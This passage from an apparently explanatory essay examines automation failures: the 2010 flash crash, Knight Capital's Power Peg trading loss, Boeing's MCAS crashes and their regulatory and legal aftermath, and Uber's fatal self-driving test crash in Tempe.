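Several market participants told Euromoney's *Securities trading* that they did not believe the fund's sale had caused the crash. Waddell & Reed said that markets normally absorb trades of this size easily, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The fund sold 75,000 contracts, only about 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day, but a daily total is a poor measure of what a thin market can absorb in 20 minutes. The regulators did not blame the fund alone, and the CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one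 culprit."

Others blamed high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this with confidential records showing which account made each E-mini trade. They identified the 16 most active accounts that had bought and sold throughout the previous three days without building up large holdings. The way these traders' holdings moved with prices did not change significantly as the market crashed, but slower market makers changed their behaviour.

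This is good evidence that the high-frequency traders did not suddenly behave differently, but their normal behaviour offered little protection. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, a small fraction of what the fund was selling. They also tended to sell just before the price fell, on ordinary days as well as on 6 May. The study is not fully independent of the official account. Its authors had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the joint report relied partly on an early version of their analysis.

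In 2015, prosecutors named a new suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. The CFTC (2015) accused him of "spoofing", or misleading other traders by placing orders he meant to cancel. His program placed four to six very large sell orders a few steps above the best price, where others could see them but were unlikely to accept them. As the market moved, the program repriced the orders to keep them from being filled.

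The program ran for more than two hours on 6 May and stopped just before the steepest fall. Prosecutors estimated that Sarao's orders made up 20 to 29% of the sell orders in the E-mini's book during that time (BrokeAndBroker, *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*). He made about $879,000 that day. In 2016, he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud and admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May, according to the CFTC (2016). In January 2020, a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement, his lawyers at Dechert (2020) reported.

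Sarao's guilty plea shows that he tried to deceive the market, but not whether he helped cause the crash. Aldrich and colleagues studied every change in the order book and found that orders as far from the best price as his had little or no effect on later prices. They thought it "highly unlikely" that he had caused the crash and found the joint report's explanation consistent with the data. They could not rule out that some firms' programs had reacted to his orders by leaving the market, because the firms keep their programs secret.

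A commentary on the settlement, *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, objects that Sarao's conduct that day was routine for him. The CFTC says he used his program on more than 400 trading days, and nearly all of them passed without a crash. This is a good argument against the idea that his trading was enough to cause the crash by itself, but a weaker one against the CFTC's claim that he added to an imbalance that became dangerous when combined with other events.

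### A crash that no firm controlled

The flash crash resembles one of Perrow's normal accidents. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* makes this comparison, likening modern markets to a nuclear power plant. The firms' programs mostly did what their owners intended, and many firms also had working off switches. But when enough market makers switched off their programs at once, they took away the buyers that everyone else was relying on. No firm could control this combined effect, even though each could control its own program.

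Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) write in *The Flash Crash* that a crash like this can be "extremely costly" for the large seller itself, because a seller trading in one market depends on the buyers there. Waddell & Reed therefore had good reason to choose a gentler program, as it had done before. But a market maker that stayed to buy would have borne all the risk, while every other trader shared the benefit. It was therefore sensible for each market maker to leave, even though leaving made the crash worse.

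Knight Capital's failure occurred inside the company, which paid for most of it. The view that firms are careless only when others pay therefore fits this case less well than the events described above.

### Knight Capital's forgotten program

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. One of its main systems was an order router called SMARS, which received customers' orders and sent them to exchanges. Knight called each customer's order a "parent" order and the smaller orders that SMARS sent out to fill it "child" orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how SMARS failed. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

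SMARS contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold for a parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, the function would send child orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

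In the summer of 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for the Retail Liquidity Program, a new service for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once activated it. Reusing the flag was safe only if every server received the new code. Knight began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work.

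The new service opened on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Seven of the servers then handled the new orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which began trading without any limit on quantity. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

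### Why Knight could not stop it quickly

Senior staff noticed a large position building up as soon as the market opened, but they could not quickly trace its source because it was in an account that Knight used for several kinds of unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would stop orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Another part of Knight's software had correctly recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

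Knight also had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians looked for the cause while SMARS was still trading. As is common when software fails just after an update, they went back to the previous version, removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. The previous version contained the fault, and orders carrying the reused flag were still coming in, so those seven servers began running Power Peg as well.

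SMARS had no automatic shutdown, though Knight knew how to build one. One of its trading groups had software that stopped certain strategies when their losses passed a limit. The technicians probably could have stopped SMARS much sooner by disconnecting it, but they would have had to recognize that this was worth doing before they understood the fault. They tried instead to keep a valuable system running while they repaired it, which was understandable but very expensive.

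### What Knight did not know

Knight could not expect others to bear its losses, unlike the company in Shavell's model or the mortgage lenders in Greenspan's testimony. Its trades gave some investors worse prices and others better ones, but Knight was left holding the shares. To survive, it raised about $400 million within a week from outside investors, who received most of the company in return. It merged with another trading firm, GETCO, in July 2013.

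Knight also had almost nothing to gain from the omissions that ruined it. The SEC concluded that simply double-checking the installation could have prevented the disaster. Checking eight servers would have cost very little, so it is hard to believe that anyone at Knight knowingly risked losing $460 million to save that money. The company misjudged its risk because it did not know that Power Peg could still run, that Power Peg no longer counted its trades, or that one server lacked the new code.

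Knight had opportunities to find this out. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to produce real price quotes on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added the test data to a checklist, but did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Optimists about self-interest expect firms to learn from small, early failures like this one, but Knight learned too narrow a lesson.

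In a formal review before a new federal rule took effect in July 2011, Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate that he believed confirmed the firm's compliance, after eight senior employees had signed similar statements.

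The launch date may have contributed. The SEC approved the exchange's new service on 3 July, 29 days before it opened, and Knight started installing its code five days before the opening. A broker that was not ready by then could have lost business to competitors. Installing the code in stages was a sensible precaution, but it probably revealed little, because no orders for the new service arrived until it opened. The fault therefore first took effect on all customers' orders at once.

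But the SEC blames missing procedures and does not say that haste caused the technician's mistake. The deadline also cannot explain why Knight had left Power Peg on its servers for nine years or failed to retest it in 2005. With more time, someone might have noticed the missing code, but Knight did not require anyone to check for it.

Knight is strong evidence that bearing the cost of a failure is not enough to make a deployer careful. It is weaker evidence about how often such failures happen, since the firm had handled an enormous amount of trading without a comparable loss. The people who could have prevented the failure may have had much less at stake than the shareholders. A technician or compliance officer risks losing a job, and would get little credit for preventing an accident that nobody else expected.

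### Corrections and how they have worked

By 20 May 2010, two weeks after the flash crash, the SEC chairman, Mary Schapiro, was describing a plan to pause trading in individual stocks. Under the first version, approved in June, trading in a stock stopped for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. The regulators also wrote clearer rules for cancelling mistaken trades. In 2013, the exchanges began replacing the single-stock pauses with limit up-limit down, a system that prevents trades outside a moving price range and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of that range. They also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market, which the flash crash had not reached. The first halt now comes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day.

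In November 2010, the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers that send orders to have automatic controls. These must block orders that appear to be mistakes or would take the firm past a preset financial limit. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them each year.

Knight was already subject to this rule when it failed. The SEC (2013) fined it $12 million, less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, in the first case brought under the rule. The fine can hardly have given Knight much more reason to be careful, though other brokers may have learned from it what the SEC expected them to check. The rule's requirement for specific controls was more useful than the fine, but Knight had not properly installed those controls.

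Pauses for individual stocks could not have replaced those controls. Knight bought some shares and sold others, and its trading moved many of them by less than 10%. A pause triggered by price may stop a crash in one stock while a firm keeps losing money in a hundred others.

A study summarized in CFA Institute's *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* predicted in 2012 that the reforms would reduce such disruptions, but that another flash crash could still happen from a different cause. The prediction has largely proved correct. Kirilenko and colleagues point to sudden swings in the market for US government bonds in October 2014, and the British pound fell sharply within minutes in October 2016. The new stock-market pauses did not cover either market.

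The pauses have also caused problems. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 stocks and funds. A fund's price depends on the shares it owns, so market makers struggled to value funds while some of those shares were not trading. The exchanges later changed the rules to reduce unnecessary halts. In June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes the permitted price ranges paused trading in dozens of stocks, and Berkshire Hathaway's main shares briefly appeared to have lost more than 99% of their value. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the mistaken trades.

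The market-wide halt was mainly tested in March 2020, when a sell-off driven by fear of the pandemic triggered 15-minute halts on four days. Trading resumed smoothly each time, but prices kept falling on some of those days because investors were reacting to real bad news. After the United States announced new tariffs in April 2025, the S&P 500 fell about 5% on 3 April and about 6% on 4 April. Neither fall reached the 7% threshold for a market-wide halt, so trading continued.

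Firms' own controls have a similarly mixed record. In August 2013, a year after Knight's failure, Goldman Sachs sent thousands of wrongly priced options orders shortly after the market opened. The exchanges cancelled many of the resulting trades, which spared Goldman most of a loss that could have reached $500 million. Goldman later paid $7 million for breaking the market access rule.

In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it but passed the rest to an execution algorithm, which sold about $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. European share prices fell sharply for a few minutes. A pop-up window had listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling and could dismiss them all without reading any.

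## Investigations: Boeing's MCAS flight-control software

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed their noses down against the pilots' efforts. The crashes killed all 346 people on board and cost Boeing about $20 billion. The case is therefore a test of whether a company with a great deal to lose will keep its machines under control.

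The fullest account of Boeing's decisions is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it and harshly criticized both Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But they had about 600,000 pages of records, interviewed the managers in charge of the aircraft, and acknowledged several points in Boeing's favour.

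### New engines on an old design

The 737 first entered service in 1968. In December 2010, Boeing's European rival Airbus launched the A320neo, with engines expected to use up to 15% less fuel. The next month, the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees that the company would probably replace the 737 with a new aircraft rather than put new engines on it. A few months later, the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, reportedly phoned Boeing to say he was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets.

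By the end of August 2011, Boeing had launched a 737 with new engines and had commitments from five airlines for 496 of them. An industry analyst put the cost of this approach at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

The engines on the previous 737 cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing mounted the larger new engines further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the pilots added thrust when the nose was already high, it tended to rise further and bring the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In a tight, high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test, the control column also slackened as pilots pulled it back, when the force should have changed smoothly.

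Boeing's engineers first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem well enough, so they turned to software. When a sensor on the side of the nose showed too high an angle of attack, MCAS would move the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

### How MCAS became more powerful

The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

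Boeing first designed MCAS to correct the aircraft's behaviour in high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016, its managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speed, to meet the FAA's rules on how an aircraft behaves near a stall. Air pushes less hard on the tail at low speed, so the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. But airliners also fly relatively slowly just after take-off, when they have little height to recover from a mistake.

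When Boeing redesigned MCAS, it did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was one of the two managers who approved the redesign. He told the House committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that one of Boeing's own test pilots had been slow to counter it in a simulator. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

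### From a false reading to a dive

The failure began when a sensor showed the nose much higher than it was. MCAS responded by moving the stabilizer to push the nose down. The pilots could pull back on the control column and use switches on it to move the stabilizer back towards its earlier position. But the sensor still gave a false reading, so after a short pause MCAS pushed the nose down again.

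Pilots could survive several MCAS activations, but only if they reversed nearly all of each stabilizer movement. If they reversed three quarters of each one, four activations would leave the stabilizer as far out of place as a single uncorrected activation. To end the cycle, they had to cut electrical power to the stabilizer with two switches and then adjust it by hand.

One crew used the stabilizer cutout switches to stop MCAS the day before the first crash. A mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, had just fitted their Lion Air 737 MAX with a second-hand sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down, and the two pilots struggled against it until a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, recognized the problem and told them to use the switches. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported some of the warnings he had seen, but not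 the stabilizer's movements or how the crew had stopped them.

The next morning, 29 October 2018, the same aircraft took off as Lion Air Flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in chronological order, without ranking them; the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces the list. Boeing had relied on a single sensor, had wrongly assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a malfunction, and had given them no guidance on MCAS. The investigators also cited the badly repaired sensor, the incomplete report from the previous flight, and the crew's difficulty in managing so many alarms at once, a weakness that instructors had already noticed in training. They also found that Boeing's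 assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines and that its use of one sensor had met every certification requirement.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi. The left angle-of-attack sensor began giving false readings soon after take-off, and MCAS activated four times. The aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board.

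Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS, according to The Jakarta Post (2023). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in the investigation, objected that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the pilots' training and performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB's view that "appropriate crew management of the event" under existing procedures would have saved the aircraft. The NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and complained that Ethiopia's final report left out the evidence for this. The report also omitted the NTSB's comments, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself.

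Both sides had national interests at stake, since Ethiopia's government owns the airline and Boeing is a major American manufacturer, although the NTSB is independent of Boeing and the FAA. Even if the NTSB was right on both points, that does little to excuse the design. Birds often hit aircraft, so Boeing should have expected bird strikes to break sensors. A skilled crew might have saved the aircraft, but if a system needs every crew to act promptly and correctly, eventually one will not.

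### What Boeing knew

Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond to this kind of malfunction within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than ten, and found the result "catastrophic" because he could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. More than three years later, Boeing redesigned MCAS to be more powerful at low speed.

One test pilot's ten-second reaction in one simulator session is weak evidence of how long pilots usually take, but it was a good reason to investigate further, especially since a test pilot would probably react faster than most. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but before certification it did not use a simulator to test how pilots would cope with the combination of failures and alarms that a false activation could produce. The House committee's staff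 found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA or its customers about the result, though they acknowledged that no rule required it to.

Boeing's employees also questioned the reliance on a single sensor. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot's adjustments, an employee again raised the danger of faulty readings, but colleagues discounted it. An engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, except that "the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and eventually find the stabilizer far out of position, which is close to what happened in both crashes. Employees noticed a problem, discussed it and were reassured, as in the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA.

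Pilots could not have had the same discussion, because Boeing had removed MCAS from their operating manual. Boeing asked the FAA for permission to do this on 30 March 2016, hours after its managers had approved the redesign, and said that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee's staff could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the request with the redesign's approval.

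In 2013, a group of Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to the Speed Trim system, which earlier 737s had. According to the minutes of their meeting, they were concerned that emphasizing "a new function" might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". The description was technically accurate, since MCAS is part of the Speed Trim system, but the minutes show that they also chose it to avoid that impact.

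Boeing also knew about a missing warning. Every 737 MAX was supposed to alert its pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. More than 80% of the aircraft had no working alert. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017, planned to correct it in 2020 and went on delivering aircraft without telling the airlines. It did not consider the alert critical to safety, but Indonesia's investigators concluded that a working alert could have helped Lion Air's mechanics identify the faulty sensor.

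Boeing denied concealing MCAS. In a letter to the committee in September 2020, its lawyers wrote that employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the system by name and had called it new. The committee's staff accepted that Boeing had not hidden the system's existence from regulators or from some airlines. Four months later, Boeing admitted responsibility in a settlement for two employees who had misled the FAA about changes to MCAS, according to *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit. Both accounts can be true, because officials could know that MCAS existed without knowing how powerful it had become.

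### The price of a simulator session

Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to switch to the 737 MAX without simulator training, which would make the new plane cheaper for airlines that already had 737s. Teal described avoiding this training as a "design objective" of the programme. Boeing announced in July 2014 that these pilots would not need a simulator course, before the FAA had decided the matter. In August 2016, the FAA provisionally agreed that training on a computer would be enough, and estimated that it would take about two hours.

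Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines, the aircraft's first US customer, at least $1 million off the price of each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

The training target also affected the design. In 2013, an engineer proposed a computer-based airspeed indicator that pilots could compare with the ordinary readings. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. In March 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot wrote of a possible simulator requirement, "Boeing will not allow that to happen." He talked at least one foreign airline out of simulator training and later told a colleague that he had saved the company "a sick amount" of money. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

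The schedule was also tight. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 they cut 2,000 work hours from testing the aircraft's electronics to save money. The House staff do not show that those hours would have exposed the fault in MCAS.

The FAA was supposed to check Boeing's work independently, but it delegated much of that job to Boeing employees known as authorized representatives, who judged on the FAA's behalf whether Boeing's designs met the rules. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test, and one had raised the danger of faulty sensor readings, but the House staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

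By January 2020, the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion. Avoiding the $400 million Southwest rebate would have justified at most about a 2% chance of a loss that size. Boeing stood to gain more than the rebate, because easy training also helped it sell aircraft to other airlines, and the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each one. But the second sensor was already on the aircraft, and connecting it to MCAS would probably have cost far less than Boeing risked by leaving it unconnected.

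Boeing therefore seems more likely to have misjudged the danger than to have knowingly risked the company's future. Teal's ignorance of the system he approved also suggests this. But the pressures probably contributed to the misjudgement. Evidence that pilots needed practice in handling MCAS would have supported requiring simulator training, so Boeing's staff had a reason not to look for it too closely.

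### The months between the crashes

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing had a real example of the failure. According to the weak version of the self-interest argument, Boeing would then correct the system. It did start designing new software, but it kept building the aircraft in the meantime, and airlines kept flying it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air Flight 610 crashes |
| 6 November | Boeing directs pilots to an existing procedure for dealing with the stabilizer, without naming MCAS |
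| 7 November | The FAA makes the procedure compulsory, after deleting a reference to MCAS from its draft order |
| 10 November | Boeing describes MCAS to airlines, some of which have asked about it |
| December | The FAA estimates how many more crashes to expect |
| 30 January 2019 | Boeing argues that pilots need only printed material about MCAS |
| 8 February | An internal FAA draft review finds that Boeing complied with the rules |
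| 1 March | The FAA warns Boeing that printed material may not be enough for the revised software |
| 10 March | Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashes |

The FAA estimated in December that, without a correction to MCAS, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its life, killing more than 2,900 people. If the fleet flew for 45 years, that would be an average of one crash every three years.

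A crash every three years means about an 8% chance of one in any three months, and the chance would have been lower at first because airlines had received only a small part of the eventual fleet. Officials who expected new software within a few months could therefore have thought a crash before then was unlikely. But by the standards of modern airliners, even a few per cent was an extraordinary risk to take with a known fault. The second crash came about three months after the estimate, which is reason to suspect, though not proof, that the estimate was too low.

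The FAA said publicly that it did not have enough data to justify grounding the aircraft. It was also relying on pilots to use the switches. The crew of the Lion Air flight before the crash had used them successfully, but only after a third pilot suggested it. The FAA and Boeing were therefore still depending on the same assumption about pilots that the crash had just called into question.

Some people who needed to know about the risk may not have learned of it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee's staff a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the 15-crash estimate. He also did not recall discussing the aircraft with Boeing between the crashes, although emails show that he and a senior Boeing official had arranged a call about Lion Air in January. The staff could not establish whether the call took place.

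According to AirlineRatings' *US NTSB Criticizes Ethiopian MAX report*, the NTSB called Ethiopia's criticism of the missing documentation misleading because Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every operator of the aircraft four months before the second crash. The NTSB also rejected Ethiopia's claim that Boeing had failed to answer Ethiopian Airlines' questions about the system. Pilots received a set of instructions, but regulators did not require formal training. As late as 30 January, Boeing maintained that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manual were still valid.

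These months therefore only partly support the weak version. Boeing began repairing the system before the second crash, but it did not withdraw the aircraft during the repair, and its response to the first crash did not prevent another with much the same cause.

### The grounding and the redesign

China, the European Union and Canada stopped the 737 MAX from flying before the United States did. The FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Airliner Watch (2023), as reviewers found further safety problems. Some people had expected a simple software change to return the aircraft to service quickly.

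Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors and to stop it activating repeatedly. In January 2020, it also recommended that pilots train in a simulator before flying the aircraft again, which it had tried to avoid since the start of the programme. These were substantial corrections to the faults investigators had identified. But Boeing made them while governments had grounded the aircraft, so they do not show how much it would have changed voluntarily, or how soon.

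Airliner Watch puts the eventual cost to Boeing at more than $20 billion. Based on Moody's estimate of the profit per aircraft, Boeing would have had to deliver about 1,300 to 1,700 planes to earn that much.

### Boeing, the airlines and the pilots

Boeing decided to put MCAS on the aircraft, but airlines decided to carry passengers in it and pilots had to control it. Boeing, the airlines and the pilots all had a strong interest in avoiding a crash.

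Boeing had the most knowledge, though it was scattered among engineers, test pilots and managers. It could change the software, and it paid heavily when the software failed. Of the three, only Boeing profited from selling more aircraft, and only its employees had reason to fear that closer study would lead to costly training.

The airlines depended on what Boeing told them. Many wanted to keep training cheap themselves, and Southwest had written that aim into its contract, but they were judging the savings without knowing what MCAS could do or that the disagreement alert did not work. The airlines lost money too, with Southwest reportedly losing $67,000 a day on each of its 34 grounded aircraft, or about $2.3 million in total. Lion Air had less direct control over the fault than Boeing, but better maintenance or a complete report from the previous crew might have prevented its crash.

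Before November 2018, most of the pilots did not know that MCAS existed, even though they were supervising it and their own lives were at stake. They could stop it with the switches, but they had no way to see what was moving the stabilizer, and several other alarms were going off at the same time.

The pilots' experience did not make up for this. Both Lion Air pilots had flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours, and the Ethiopian captain for more than 5,500, though his first officer had only 207. By the time of the Ethiopian flight, pilots should at least have known of MCAS from the instructions. Ethiopian Airlines had bought a simulator for the new model, but the captain had reportedly not trained on it.

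### The criminal case

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA. The same day, the department filed an agreement to postpone the prosecution, in which Boeing accepted responsibility. A court later found that the department had violated the rights of the victims' families by not consulting them about the agreement. In May 2024, the department announced that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but the plea deal never took effect.

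Prosecutors agreed in May 2025 to drop the criminal case against Boeing. They cited improvements in its quality control and anti-fraud programmes and said a trial would be risky, according to Fortune (2025). In return, Boeing agreed to pay or invest $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for victims' families, and its own safety and quality work. When Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge that November, Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant and did not have to accept an independent monitor.

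O'Connor thought he had no authority to refuse the dismissal, but wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" to keep the public safe (Insurance Journal, 2026). The families appealed. On 31 March 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled that prosecutors had respected the families' rights in making the 2025 agreement, and that it had no power to review the dismissal. The court refused to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026). The dismissal stands, and prosecutors can bring the charge again only if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

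Civil claims have continued. In August 2026, a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. The same award for each of the 346 deaths would total about $10 billion, roughly half of what the crashes and the grounding cost Boeing.

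## Investigations and company accounts: self-driving cars and AI models

Boeing's engineers wrote the rule that MCAS followed, so they could in principle have worked out what it would do for any sensor reading. Builders of self-driving cars and AI models can't do this for the parts of their systems that use machine learning. They give a program many examples, such as labelled pictures of cyclists and pedestrians, and a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside it until its outputs mostly fit the examples. Reading those numbers seldom shows how the program will treat something unlike its examples. Builders find that out mainly by testing, so they may not know how the program will behave in situations they haven't tested.

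Some of that testing has to happen on public streets, where a failure can hurt people, because a private track cannot reproduce everything that happens there. The first self-driving car to kill a pedestrian belonged to Uber, the ride-hailing company.

### Uber in Tempe

Uber's self-driving unit tested converted Volvo SUVs on public roads with a paid operator in the driver's seat. Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of the SUVs hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

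The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The computer had to classify her before it could predict where she was going.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
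| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a crash imminent |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been. She was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept treating her as a new object that had not yet moved. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

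The computer recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it not to brake for the first second of an emergency, so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator during that second. After that second, it could brake hard only if doing so would prevent the crash, not if it would only make the crash less severe. It sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

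The car was travelling at 43 mph with about 22 metres left, so stopping in time would have taken a deceleration of roughly 0.86 g (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity). Police tests found that the car could average 0.92 g on that road, but Uber had limited its system to 0.71 g.

Engineers expect unstable classifications from a system that is still learning. The rules about discarding history and delaying the brakes, however, were ordinary design decisions that Uber's staff could have looked up at any time. Machine learning made the system harder to predict, but much of what went wrong in Tempe could have been inspected as easily as MCAS.

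Uber relied on the operator to catch such errors. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

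Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes were not designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but the standard car also stopped in time or slowed substantially in an independent track test in Britain.

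### What Uber knew and what it wanted

Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and their operators routinely met people crossing in the middle of the road. The company used motorized dummies to train operators for this hazard, so people at Uber knew about it, but the software did not allow for it properly.

The company also had reason to doubt its operators. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the recording simpler and that the change let it run more cars. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that some employees had objected on safety grounds. Uber had cameras facing the operators but seldom checked the video. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018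 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule and dismissed nine of them.

12 News, citing the New York Times, reported that Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between operator interventions in Arizona, while Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, averaged about 5,600 in California. Differences in how the companies count interventions and in the roads they drive on are unlikely to explain a 400-fold gap. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) reports that a leaked email had also warned Uber's top management about frequent accidents.

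The evidence about motives comes mainly from seven current and former employees who spoke to Business Insider in 2018, and from internal emails its reporter saw. The leaders of Uber's self-driving unit feared that the company's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close the unit, and they planned to impress him with a demonstration ride in about April 2018. In a November 2017 document, a product manager asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a later public demonstration. Two days afterwards, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own.

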